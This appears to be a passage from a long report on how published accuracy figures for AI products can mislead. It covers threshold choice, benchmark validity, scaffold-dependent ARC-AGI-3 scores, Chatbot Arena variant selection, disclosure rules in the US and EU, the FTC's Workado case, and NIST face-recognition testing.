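Averaging over groups hides the people for whom a system works worst, such as Somali-speaking families in the Seattle translation study. Publishing a separate figure for each group, with the number of cases and a confidence interval, remedies this. The intervals matter because the worst result among many small groups is partly due to chance. For example, speech recognition services did worst for people with global aphasia, but only 12 participants had it.

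Measuring errors per small unit, such as each sentence in a scribe's note, makes the error rate look lower. Vendors should also report errors per document or note, because customers can't reliably convert one rate into the other without knowing how much errors cluster.

Weighting all errors equally usually hides the dangerous ones. For example, Parakeet's word error rate on workplace recordings was about the same as Whisper's, even though Parakeet lost far more phone numbers and file paths. Counting serious errors separately would solve this, provided the testers define "serious" before they see the outputs. But reviewers disagree about severity, and serious errors are rare, so a precise estimate requires a much larger sample.

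A vendor can also choose the threshold for a positive result after seeing the scores. Suppose it picks the highest threshold that flags all n diseased patients in a test and publishes a sensitivity of 100%. If one more diseased patient arrives from the same population, each of the n + 1 patients is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the chance of missing the new one is 1/(n + 1). The expected sensitivity for new patients is about 95% with 20 diseased patients in the test, and about 99.5% with 200.

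This bias is small in a large study, but using the same threshold at another hospital can do much more damage. The pneumonia model from Mount Sinai lost more than half of its specificity at the National Institutes of Health. None of the seven cases shows a vendor choosing a threshold after the test, but testers can easily prevent this by requiring vendors to fix the threshold in advance. The companies in the study of US veterans' photographs had to supply software that was already locked.

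### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

Scoring problems are part of a wider question about whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, which social scientists call construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading AI conferences, examined how the creators of language-model benchmarks address this question. According to the review, a weak link between a benchmark's tasks and the ability it is named after can lead to poorly supported scientific claims and misguided policy. The review includes a checklist for creators of new benchmarks.

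*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two statistical checks. Benchmarks of the same ability, such as the many tests of mathematical reasoning, should give similar results (convergent validity). They should also agree with each other more than with benchmarks of other abilities (discriminant validity). The simplest way to express this is a latent factor model, in which each score depends on an ability that nobody can observe directly:

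score = λ × ability + error

Here λ is how strongly a benchmark reflects the ability. If all quantities are standardised and the errors are independent, two benchmarks with λ of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A much lower correlation would suggest that at least one of them mostly measures something else.

These checks would help with speech recognition, where word error rate is a poor guide to whether a system invents sentences. But they can't detect every gap, because correlation depends on how models compare with each other, not on how accurate they are. The classifiers ranked almost exactly the same on the rebuilt ImageNet as on the original, so the two benchmarks would pass a test of convergent validity, even though accuracy was more than 11 points lower on the rebuilt one. A company could rely on either benchmark to choose between products, but its conclusion about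 whether the best product is good enough would depend on which one it used.

### Testing another version or set-up

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises a score of 99.9%. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported both this score and 62.7% for the same model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, having used two scaffolds. With the standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

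The two headline scores also come from different reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before acting. Comparing scores at the same setting isolates the effect of the scaffold.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
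| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

Reasoning effort made a large difference with the standard scaffold and almost none with the Provider Adapter, so the scaffold's effect depends on the level of reasoning effort.

The argument over which score is right began with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official set-up held the model back. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it had scored 7.8% in that set-up, which discarded its reasoning after every action. With OpenAI's settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons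 fair.

Both positions are reasonable. The standard score is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter score is a better guide for a customer who will use OpenAI's features. At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter run was also cheaper, at about $17,000 instead of $26,000. But it is a mistake to mix the two scores when comparing models. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% suggests an improvement of 92 points, but the improvement was 55 points when both models used the standard scaffold.

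ARC Prize now reports scores with a provider adapter and with the standard scaffold, and labels them clearly, which is the right solution. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that ARC Prize published both scores on the day GPT-6 Astra launched, so anyone who read past OpenAI's headline could see the difference. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100% with a provider adapter and 70.3% with the standard scaffold, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest standard score, 81.2%, so ranking models by their best published scores could change the order.

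A tester's own software can also change scores. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench Verified scaffold, test environments and limits on how much text a model could process, and the models it retested scored significantly higher. Epoch AI gave the new set-up its own version number and by default shows only results from that version onwards. Without this, a reader could easily have mistaken the effect of the new set-up for an improvement in the models.

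Testing a different version of the product from the one deployed can bias the error rate in either direction. OpenAI's update in late 2023 fixed most of the hallucinations found in the first Whisper audit, so an old audit can make a current product look worse than it is. If a vendor tests its most expensive version but mostly sells a cheaper one, the result makes the product look better than the version most customers use. Every published error rate should include the exact version, settings and test date, and the vendor should repeat the test after a major update.

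### Running one's own tests and publishing the best result

Vendors that run their own tests can repeat them until they like the result. In Ontario's unsupervised test of scribes, a product that makes a serious error in half of its notes would have had a 25% chance of producing two notes without a serious error. If its vendor generated three versions of each note and submitted the best, the chance would rise to 77% (0.875²). There is no evidence that any vendor did this.

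In the English eye-screening study, the researchers avoided the problem by running the software themselves. This takes more work than collecting results from vendors, and it excludes products that can't run offline.

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and each model gets a score based on the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the site let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4 in 2025. The version on the leaderboard was also not guaranteed to be the one customers could use.

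To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the site. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The gap between the identical copies was pure chance, and the uncertainty in the scores is enough to explain it. Each had a 95% confidence interval of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. If a company submits N equally good versions, their scores follow a normal distribution, and it publishes the highest, the expected gain is the standard error multiplied by a number that grows slowly with N:

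| Versions tested | Multiplier | Expected gain from luck alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points |

A company can gain more if its versions differ in quality, and that part of the gain is real as long as it releases the version it tested. The part due to luck will disappear when someone tests the model again. Singh and colleagues also simulated the total gain, but their results are inconsistent, with about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. They couldn't measure how much Meta gained because they had no access to the scores of its private versions.

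Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they began the study because they thought their models appeared too rarely. That is a conflict of interest, but the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their opinion of the site. They recommend that the site publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. For other benchmarks, a simpler remedy is to choose the best version on one set of cases and publish its score on a fresh set.

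Singh and colleagues also tested how much a company could gain by training on data from the site. Increasing this data from none to 70% of a model's training mix raised its win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Companies whose models appeared more often received more of this data. A high score could therefore reflect training on the kinds of questions the site's visitors ask.

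Vendors can also choose which benchmarks to report, as well as which runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, comments that OpenAI had, "as always", partly chosen its launch graphs to show its models at their best. OpenAI's fuller announcement had more results. Even if every graph is accurate, a customer who sees only the favourable ones will expect too much. A vendor could avoid this by naming its benchmarks before testing the model and reporting all of them.

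### The objection that auditors choose hard cases

Auditors who concentrate on difficult speakers, languages or tasks will find a higher error rate than most customers experience. Evaluators can also make a test harder by accident. Of the three versions of ImageNet, the one that Recht and colleagues built to match the original benchmark lowered accuracy by nearly 12 points.

When an audit reports a separate error rate for each group, anyone can correct for the audit's choice of cases. If group k makes up a share wₖ of real use and has an error rate eₖ, the overall error rate in real use is the sum of wₖ × eₖ over all groups.

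In the first Whisper audit, 41% of segments came from speakers with aphasia, a far larger share than most customers would have. Leaving those segments out lowers the hallucination rate from 1.4% to 1.2%, so the choice of speakers explains little of the result. In the Seattle translation study, the choice of languages explains most of the average error rate, which falls from 48% to about 15% for a hospital that translates mostly into Spanish. The error rate for Somali families is still 92%, whatever the hospital's average.

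OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified shows how selection can inflate a fault rate. OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed and found faults in 59.4% of them, so quoting that figure for the whole benchmark is an exaggeration. The faulty tasks it found make up 16% of the benchmark, though the true rate could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the rest.

Several of the strongest studies didn't select hard cases. The Sheffield researchers used consecutive X-rays that family doctors had requested, and the English eye-screening study used two years of visits to one programme. The gap METR found can't come from harder inputs either, because the maintainers reviewed the same code that was tested.

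Cases that are hard for software may be easy for people. Recht and colleagues tested people on CIFAR-10, the other image benchmark they rebuilt, and found no significant difference in average human accuracy between the original images and the new ones that were hardest for the models. A customer would reasonably expect software with "human-level" accuracy to handle such images, so it is fair to include them in a test.

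Vendors' choices shift the results in the opposite direction. Most of the companies invited to the eye-screening studies did not take part, and audits that rely on volunteers probably understate the error rates of the whole market.

Publication bias is harder to rule out, because an audit that finds a large gap is more newsworthy than one that finds none. Some favourable results do get published. Transpara met its vendor's benchmark in New York before the researchers checked where its marks were, and one study of emergency department instructions found machine translation into Chinese about as good as professional interpreters' work. But nobody knows how many audits remain unpublished, so the seven cases can't be used to estimate the average gap across all AI products.

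## What vendors must disclose about accuracy

A company can usually sell transcription, translation or coding software in the United States without publishing an error rate. Medical devices and some hospital software have stricter rules. The European Union will require accuracy figures for high-risk systems, but not before December 2027.

| Rule | Products covered | Accuracy information required | Status in early December 2026 |
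| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FDA clearance summaries | Medical devices sold in the US | A public summary, with no fixed list of accuracy figures | In force |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | High-risk AI systems | Accuracy levels and metrics, in the customer's instructions | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US health-IT rule (HTI-1) | Predictive tools in certified health-record software | 31 items, including validation and performance | Ends on 28 December 2026 |
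| California's SB 53 | Frontier AI models | Nothing on ordinary error rates | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier AI models | Nothing on ordinary error rates | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| US law against deceptive advertising | Any product | Evidence for whatever the vendor chooses to claim | In force |

### What the FDA's public summaries leave out

When the FDA clears a device, it publishes a short summary, normally written by the manufacturer, of what the product does and how the company tested it. Two studies counted what these summaries contain. One, described in Allegretto's *Do AI validation studies leave out key information?*, covered 151 imaging algorithms cleared between 2008 and 2021. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined all 168 machine-learning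 devices the FDA authorised in 2024.

| Information in the summary | Share of devices | Devices studied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference standard | 51.6% | Imaging, 2008–2021 |
| Whether the data came from one site or several | 35.8% | Imaging, 2008–2021 |
| Details of the scanners | 5.3% | Imaging, 2008–2021 |
| Patient demographics | 4% | Imaging, 2008–2021 |
| Patients' sex | 43.5% | All types, 2024 |
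| Patients' race or ethnicity | 15.5% | All types, 2024 |
| Both sensitivity and specificity | 29.2% | All types, 2024 |

The last figure looks worse than it is, because sensitivity and specificity don't apply to software that only sharpens an image or measures an organ. But nearly every product is tested on patients, so there is less excuse for leaving out their age and sex. Reporting has improved. Almarie and colleagues cite an earlier review in which race or ethnicity was reported for only 3.6% of devices authorised from 1995 to 2023.

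Prospective data, which researchers collect after planning the test, are rarer still. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) linked only 34 of 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Three had a trial whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. The count of 34 is probably too low, because the researchers took registration numbers from the FDA's pages and could miss trials that began after clearance. They also point out that the FDA has monitoring information it doesn't publish. A missing figure therefore doesn't prove that nobody measured it, but hospitals can't use unpublished figures.

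On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked for practical ways to measure devices' performance in use and to detect "performance drift", with replies due by 1 December (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). The request imposes no duties on manufacturers.

### The EU AI Act's postponed duties

Under Article 15 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must be suitably accurate and robust throughout its life, and its accuracy levels and metrics "shall be declared in the accompanying instructions of use". Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known circumstances that could change the expected accuracy and, where appropriate, give the system's performance for the specific groups of people it is meant for.

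This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring evidence for a robustness claim. But the instructions go to customers rather than the public, so a hospital can't easily compare products before choosing one. The Act also doesn't prescribe a metric or a test set, so an eye-screening company could apparently declare a sensitivity calculated without ungradable photographs.

Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new compliance dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Under the original Act, those products included diagnostic software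 that needs outside review as a medical device, so the 2028 date probably applies to chest X-ray and eye-screening software. Systems already on the market get a grace period.

Coding assistants and ordinary transcription or translation software usually aren't high-risk, so most of their vendors won't have to declare an accuracy figure even then.

### The US health-IT rule and its withdrawal

The United States already had a more detailed rule for hospital software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies electronic health-record systems. HHS (2023) reported that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified software.

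Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes what the HTI-1 rule required from January 2025. Developers of certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 "source attributes". These covered the tool's intended patients, known risks, training data, validation, performance and monitoring. They also included who had carried out any external validation, though developers could state that this information wasn't available.

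ONC has now withdrawn the requirement. The final rule, HTI-5, has a publication date of 28 October 2026 and a main effective date of 28 December, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Department of Health and Human Services*. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that developers will also no longer have to manage the tools' risks as a condition of certification. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and settled on removing 14, but it kept its plan to drop the model information.

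The California Department of Justice (2026) opposed the proposal in a letter that answers ONC's reasons one by one. ONC had argued that most clinicians lack the time or training to use the information, and that there was no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at it. This lack of evidence is a weak sign of failure, since ONC made the argument in December 2025, less than a year after the requirement began. The information was also useful to people other than clinicians. Nonalgorithmic reports that most public comments opposed the removal, and that some said the real readers were hospitals' procurement and safety teams.

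California had found in its own inquiry that many hospitals relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were ethical and unbiased, and couldn't see how vendors had built them. The letter also cites a survey in which about 90% of respondents rated AI transparency as important. That is weak evidence that they would read a model card, especially as they belonged to a coalition that promotes such cards. The letter's statement that the Texas agreement with Pieces Technologies involved "false claims" is too strong, because the case never established that the claims were false.

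ONC had a better argument about unequal treatment. Certified developers had to publish information that other companies selling similar AI tools did not. But it could have asked for the rules to cover those companies too.

ONC also regards algorithm safety as a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. Nonalgorithmic replies that many tools inside health-record software fall outside the FDA's device review. Such tools can pose serious risks. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which more than half of US hospitals had used. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

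Hospitals can still write the 31 items into their contracts and test the tools themselves, but many don't test. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites one survey in which 47.4% of hospitals had not assessed their AI tools' accuracy. In another, 70.7% of hospitals that had adopted AI had assessed its accuracy. Large hospitals with data specialists can probably manage without the federal rule better than small ones.

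Even a simple record of human corrections would help. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in Texas in which AI approved 62% of requests for treatment, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. If the clinicians reversed none of the AI's approvals, they approved 58% of the requests it had not (22 of every 38). That figure shows how much of the result depended on the review, but it isn't the rate of wrongful denials, because the software had passed those requests to a person. The public learned the approval rates only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the records.

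### Frontier-model laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which aim partly at transparency, require large developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk of a model putting the wrong drug into thousands of medical notes, one patient at a time, would not normally meet that definition.

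SB 53 also requires a short public report with each new frontier model. The developer has to list the languages the model supports but not how accurate it is in any of them, so it could list Somali even if most of the model's Somali translations contained harmful errors. Illinois has added independent audits for large developers, also aimed at severe risks.

### Workado's 98%

US vendors need evidence for the accuracy claims they choose to make. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer-protection agency, alleged that Workado had deceived customers about its online tool for judging whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the FTC (2025), Workado advertised the tool as over 98% accurate "across all types of text" from generative AI programs.

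In independent testing, the tool was 53% accurate on general-purpose text, according to the FTC's complaint. Tossing a coin would have been right 50% of the time. Workado had said that it developed the tool on blog posts and Wikipedia entries as well as other material, but the FTC alleges that the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing. The change in inputs from academic to ordinary text could therefore account for most of the 45-point difference.

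The final order, which the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit dates to 28 August 2025, bans Workado from advertising the accuracy of its detection products unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". The order does not set a minimum accuracy or require Workado to publish a new figure. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), Crowell & Moring says the standard for such evidence is still developing and expects it to require information about both training and testing.

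This kind of enforcement can stop a false accuracy claim, but only one company at a time and only after customers have seen it. It also gives cautious vendors a reason to publish no number. A vendor that calls its product "highly accurate" tells customers less than one that says 98%, but is harder to prove wrong.

### A minimum disclosure

The cases suggest nine things that a vendor should publish with any accuracy figure. Each would have helped a customer interpret at least one of the results.

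| Item | What the vendor should state | Why it matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test population | Whose data, from where and when, and how common the condition was | Workado's tool was much less accurate on ordinary text |
| Exclusions | How many cases the test left out, and why | MONA's sensitivity fell by 9 points with ungradable photographs included |
| Reference standard | What counted as correct, and how reliable that judgement was | Maintainers rejected much of the code that passed SWE-bench's tests |
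| Threshold | The cut-off for a positive result, and when the vendor chose it | A pneumonia model's specificity fell from 43% to 18% at another hospital |
| Version | The exact product, settings and test date | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on one benchmark |
| Results by group | An error rate and number of cases for each relevant group | Azure made serious errors in 7% of Spanish sections and 92% of Somali ones |
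| Severe errors | A definition fixed in advance, and the rate per patient or document | Word error rate barely registers an invented sentence |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval, and how many runs the vendor made | A clean result on 12 translations is weak evidence of safety |
| Who ran the test | The tester, its funding and who chose the cases | Ontario's vendors generated their own test notes without supervision |

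In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, one of the researchers behind the study of 1,357 devices recommends that buyers ask what the trial's registration number and main outcome are, whether the test patients resemble their own, and who was left out. These questions overlap with some of the items listed here. The researcher also says that a third of radiology trials excluded pregnant women, which is true, but there were only three radiology trials, so this was one trial. The list therefore includes numbers of cases as well as percentages.

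The number of excluded cases also limits how much they can change the error rate, as with the tasks left out of SWE-bench Verified. If a vendor excluded a share x of cases and the error rate on the rest was e, the error rate for all cases is between (1 − x)e and (1 − x)e + x. With a 5% error rate and a tenth of cases excluded, the range is 4.5% to 14.5%. A vendor that thinks the upper figure is unfair can publish the outcomes of the excluded cases.

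### The list applied to a lung CT product

*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* tabulates the public test results of products approved in Japan. Among 20 products tested without a doctor, none had complete information on patients' sex, age and ethnicity or nationality, and 16 had only the number of cases. One of the better-documented products, approval number 30200BZX00202000, marks possible nodules on lung CT scans. Its test used 232 cases from five US institutions and two public databases.

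| Scanner maker | Sensitivity for nodules | False positives per patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Siemens | 69% | 2.9 |
| GE | 65% | 2.0 |
| Philips | 67% | 1.5 |
| Canon | 69% | 1.3 |
| All | 67.7% | 1.8 |

The breakdown by scanner is useful because it shows that the software made more than twice as many false marks on Siemens scans as on Canon scans, although sensitivity was the same. A hospital with Siemens equipment that planned for the average of 1.8 false marks would have underestimated its radiologists' extra work. The scanners may not be the cause of the difference, because each row presumably covers different patients.

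The review's table describes the test population much less fully. It gives the patients' country as the United States, although the application was for approval in Japan, and it omits their ages, their sex and how many had nodules. Without that last number, nobody can calculate a confidence interval for the 67.7%. The table has no columns for the other seven items on the list, so a buyer would have to search the regulator's documents or ask the manufacturer.

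Four products in the same table detect signs of COVID-19, and their results show why vendors need to report the threshold. Three had sensitivities of 87.5% to 89.6% and specificities of 37.1% to 47.1%. The fourth had a sensitivity of 77.1% and a specificity of 90.7%. It might be a better product, or it might have a higher threshold for flagging a scan. Only one of the four entries mentions a threshold, "medium or higher confidence". The 77.1% is also imprecise, since it corresponds to 64 of 83 infected patients and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 85%.

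### Cost, secrecy, outdated figures and gaming

Vendors can reasonably object that these disclosures are expensive. HHS estimates that HTI-5 will save $108.1 million a year, or about $1.55 billion in total at its 7% discount rate. But that estimate covers the whole rule, including 14 abolished criteria, so the model information must cost less. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) argues that cheaper certification will bring in more competitors and give hospitals more choice, but more choice is of limited benefit if hospitals can't tell which product is more accurate.

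Most of the nine items cost little, because a company that has run a proper test already knows its exclusions, threshold and software version. Results by group are the expensive part. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 points either way, a tester needs roughly

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 139

patients with the disease in each group. At the 1.4% prevalence of visible lung tumours in the Sheffield study, that means screening about 9,900 people per group. A small company can't be expected to do this for every age, ethnicity and scanner. It could add known disease cases to the test, or publish the small numbers it has with wide confidence intervals. A rule that demanded precise results for every group would mostly favour large vendors.

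Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to this list than it was to HTI-1, which required information about training data. A vendor can describe its test patients and publish its error rates without revealing its code, its training data or how it built the model. It can also describe the kinds of questions in a benchmark without releasing the questions themselves.

The objection that accuracy figures soon become outdated is harder to answer. Some manufacturers have a predetermined change control plan, under which the FDA approves specified kinds of updates in advance. Almarie and colleagues found such plans in 16.7% of the 2024 summaries. These plans let a company improve its software without waiting for a new clearance, but the accuracy figure in the original summary may then describe a version no longer in use. Repeating a full study after every small update would be wasteful, but a vendor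 could rerun a fixed set of cases after each update, publish the date and result, and do a new study when the product or its users change substantially.

The most serious problem is that vendors can game these disclosures. A vendor could fill in all nine items honestly after choosing an easy test, or hide a bad result among dozens of groups. Disclosure helps readers spot an easy test. If Microsoft's 2018 announcement had stated prominently that about half of its Chinese test sentences were translations from English, readers could have questioned the parity claim at once. Naming the groups and the main measure before the test would make a bad result harder to hide. Even with both remedies, a customer can't calculate from a vendor's figures how the product would have done on harder cases.

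## Who could audit error rates independently

Customers who want to know how a product performs on harder cases need someone other than the vendor to test it. NIST does this for face recognition software, in a series of evaluations that goes back to the FERET programme of the 1990s. In medicine, *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices* proposes public comparisons of competing products, and the Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting* (2026) explains how hospitals can check software they have already bought. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require yearly audits for developers of general-purpose models, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US non-profit, wants more in-depth audits.

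| | Who pays | Who holds the test data | Can vendors refuse? | Are vendors named? | Does testing continue after sale? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST's face recognition tests | US government | NIST | Yes, but many customers expect a result | Yes | Only if the vendor submits new software |
| Proposed head-to-head studies | Not specified | Researchers or the health service | Yes, but the public learns who refused | Yes | Yes, for new products and versions |
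| Hospital monitoring | The hospital | The hospital | No | Only if the hospital shares its findings | Yes |
| SB 315 audits | The developer | The developer, which must give the auditor access | No | Yes | Every year |
| AVERI's proposed audits | Usually the developer | The developer, with deep access for the auditor | Yes, unless a law or customer requires an audit | Yes | Yes |

Hospitals are the only testers in the table that can measure ordinary errors without the vendor's cooperation, but the guidance merely encourages them to share what they find.

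### Face recognition tests at NIST

Face recognition software is used for verification or identification. Verification compares two photographs to check whether they show the same person, as at a passport gate. Identification searches a database for the person in a photograph. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person.

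A vendor sends NIST a compiled program, and NIST runs it on photographs the vendor never sees. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) commits NIST to publishing all results under the vendor's name. A vendor can't withdraw after NIST receives its software, so it can't see its score before deciding whether to withdraw.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes the other precautions. NIST supplies no training images, because customers normally use the software as delivered. If a program tries to contact an outside server, NIST stops all the company's tests and deletes its reports. Vendors may submit software once every four months, partly to limit how far they can tune it to the test. That gives a company about three attempts a year. It can't hide the bad ones, unlike the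 companies that tested private versions on Chatbot Arena.

Because NIST holds both the software and the photographs, it can also break down every vendor's results by demographic group. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from US mugshots, visa applications, applications for immigration benefits and border crossings. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. If the factor is 100, software that wrongly matches one pair in 100,000 in one group wrongly matches one in 1,000 in another. A few very accurate identification algorithms showed no detectable difference in false positives. These results are seven years old, so a buyer would need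 to look up results for the current product.

Participation in NIST's facial recognition tests is voluntary, but Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* calls a NIST evaluation "table stakes" for many contracts, and some customers explicitly require one. That pressure seems to persuade vendors to take part. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* puts the number of algorithms in the verification test at more than 350. Iris ID's best placing was 112th, in a comparison of border photographs. Its software rejected 1.08% of genuine pairs at a setting that accepts one false pair in a million. Eye-screening vendors with a middling product could stay away, and most vendors invited to the English study did.

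### Cameras and operators

Vendors can easily overstate NIST's results. In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) advertised first place in most scenarios of the identification test and described its mugshot results as "demonstrating robustness and exceptional accuracy at a national scale". The database of 12 million people supports the claim about scale, but mugshots are weak evidence of robustness because police take them from the front, in controlled light.

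*Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) quotes NIST's caution on this point. With mugshot-quality photographs, the best programs failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches of a database that size. NIST expected accuracy to fall without quality checks and a dedicated place to take photographs.

NIST's tests include some lower-quality images, taken at border crossings, and in 2019 the groups with the highest false negative rates were different for these than for mugshots. With mugshots, the rates were highest for Asian and American Indian people and lowest for white and African American people. With border photographs, they were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. An agency with different cameras therefore can't assume from NIST's figures which groups will have the most errors. None of the study's four image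 sets contained surveillance camera images.

A bigger omission is the people who use the software. Investigators often set the program to return a fixed number of candidates, say 50, whether or not the person they want is in the database. If that person isn't there, all 50 are wrong, and avoiding a false accusation depends entirely on whoever reviews the list. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people vary widely in how well they do this, but their study didn't cover how people interact with the software. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) dates the first known wrongful arrest involving face recognition to 2020, and notes that this type of software had been nearly perfect in experiments with good photographs. Little research has examined how well people recognise the low-resolution faces that police often have to work with.

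The software NIST tests may also differ from the software on sale, because vendors can submit prototypes. Grother and colleagues advise owners to measure their system's accuracy on their own images. This normally requires many photographs of people whose identity the tester already knows. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025) describes a way to do it without labelling by hand. Accurate software gives high similarity scores to pairs of photographs showing the same person and low scores to other pairs, so a tester can estimate error rates from how the two clusters of scores are distributed. The clusters presumably overlap more when photographs are blurred, which would make the method less reliable on the images police most need to test.

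### Open comparisons of medical products

Cleland and colleagues want medical AI to have something similar to NIST's published rankings. They propose these steps:

1. Researchers define the task, the patients and the setting.
2. They search systematically for every approved product whose intended use matches, instead of inviting the vendors they happen to know. Regulators would help by providing searchable databases of approved products.
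3. They assemble a test set that resembles the real patients, has labels made to a single standard, and played no part in developing any of the products.
4. Before the test, they register the study and fix the sensitivity and specificity that a product must reach.
5. They admit only companies that agree to publication under their own names, and publish a list of every company invited and how it replied.
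6. They run the test, publish the results, and repeat it as new products and versions appear.

The third step is probably the most expensive, because the test set needs enough of the most dangerous cases. Measuring a sensitivity of about 97% to within 2 percentage points takes about 280 cases. Proliferative retinopathy appeared at about 1% of visits in the English study, so finding that many would take about 28,500 visits. If the disease were equally common in every group, reaching the same precision for Black patients alone, who made up 17% of that population, would take about 168,000 visits, which few places have. Cleland and colleagues want studies to have enough critical cases from important groups while representing the whole population. One way to do both is to add known cases and weight the results to match the real mix of patients.

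Fixing the pass mark in advance would prevent what happened in Ontario, where an AI scribe could win approval with no points for accuracy. It would also force the health service to decide how many false alarms it will accept for each extra case detected, before anyone knows which vendor will benefit.

Cleland and colleagues acknowledge that a company whose own data already support its claims takes a commercial risk by entering an independent study. In return, it gets more credible evidence and may learn where its product is weak. Cleland and colleagues suggest that policymakers recommend such studies for procurement decisions and that journals require authors to name products. A national screening programme could go further and consider only products that had taken part. Vendors that refused would then be ineligible for the contract, which is a stronger incentive to take part than being listed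 among the companies that declined.

### Checking a product the hospital already uses

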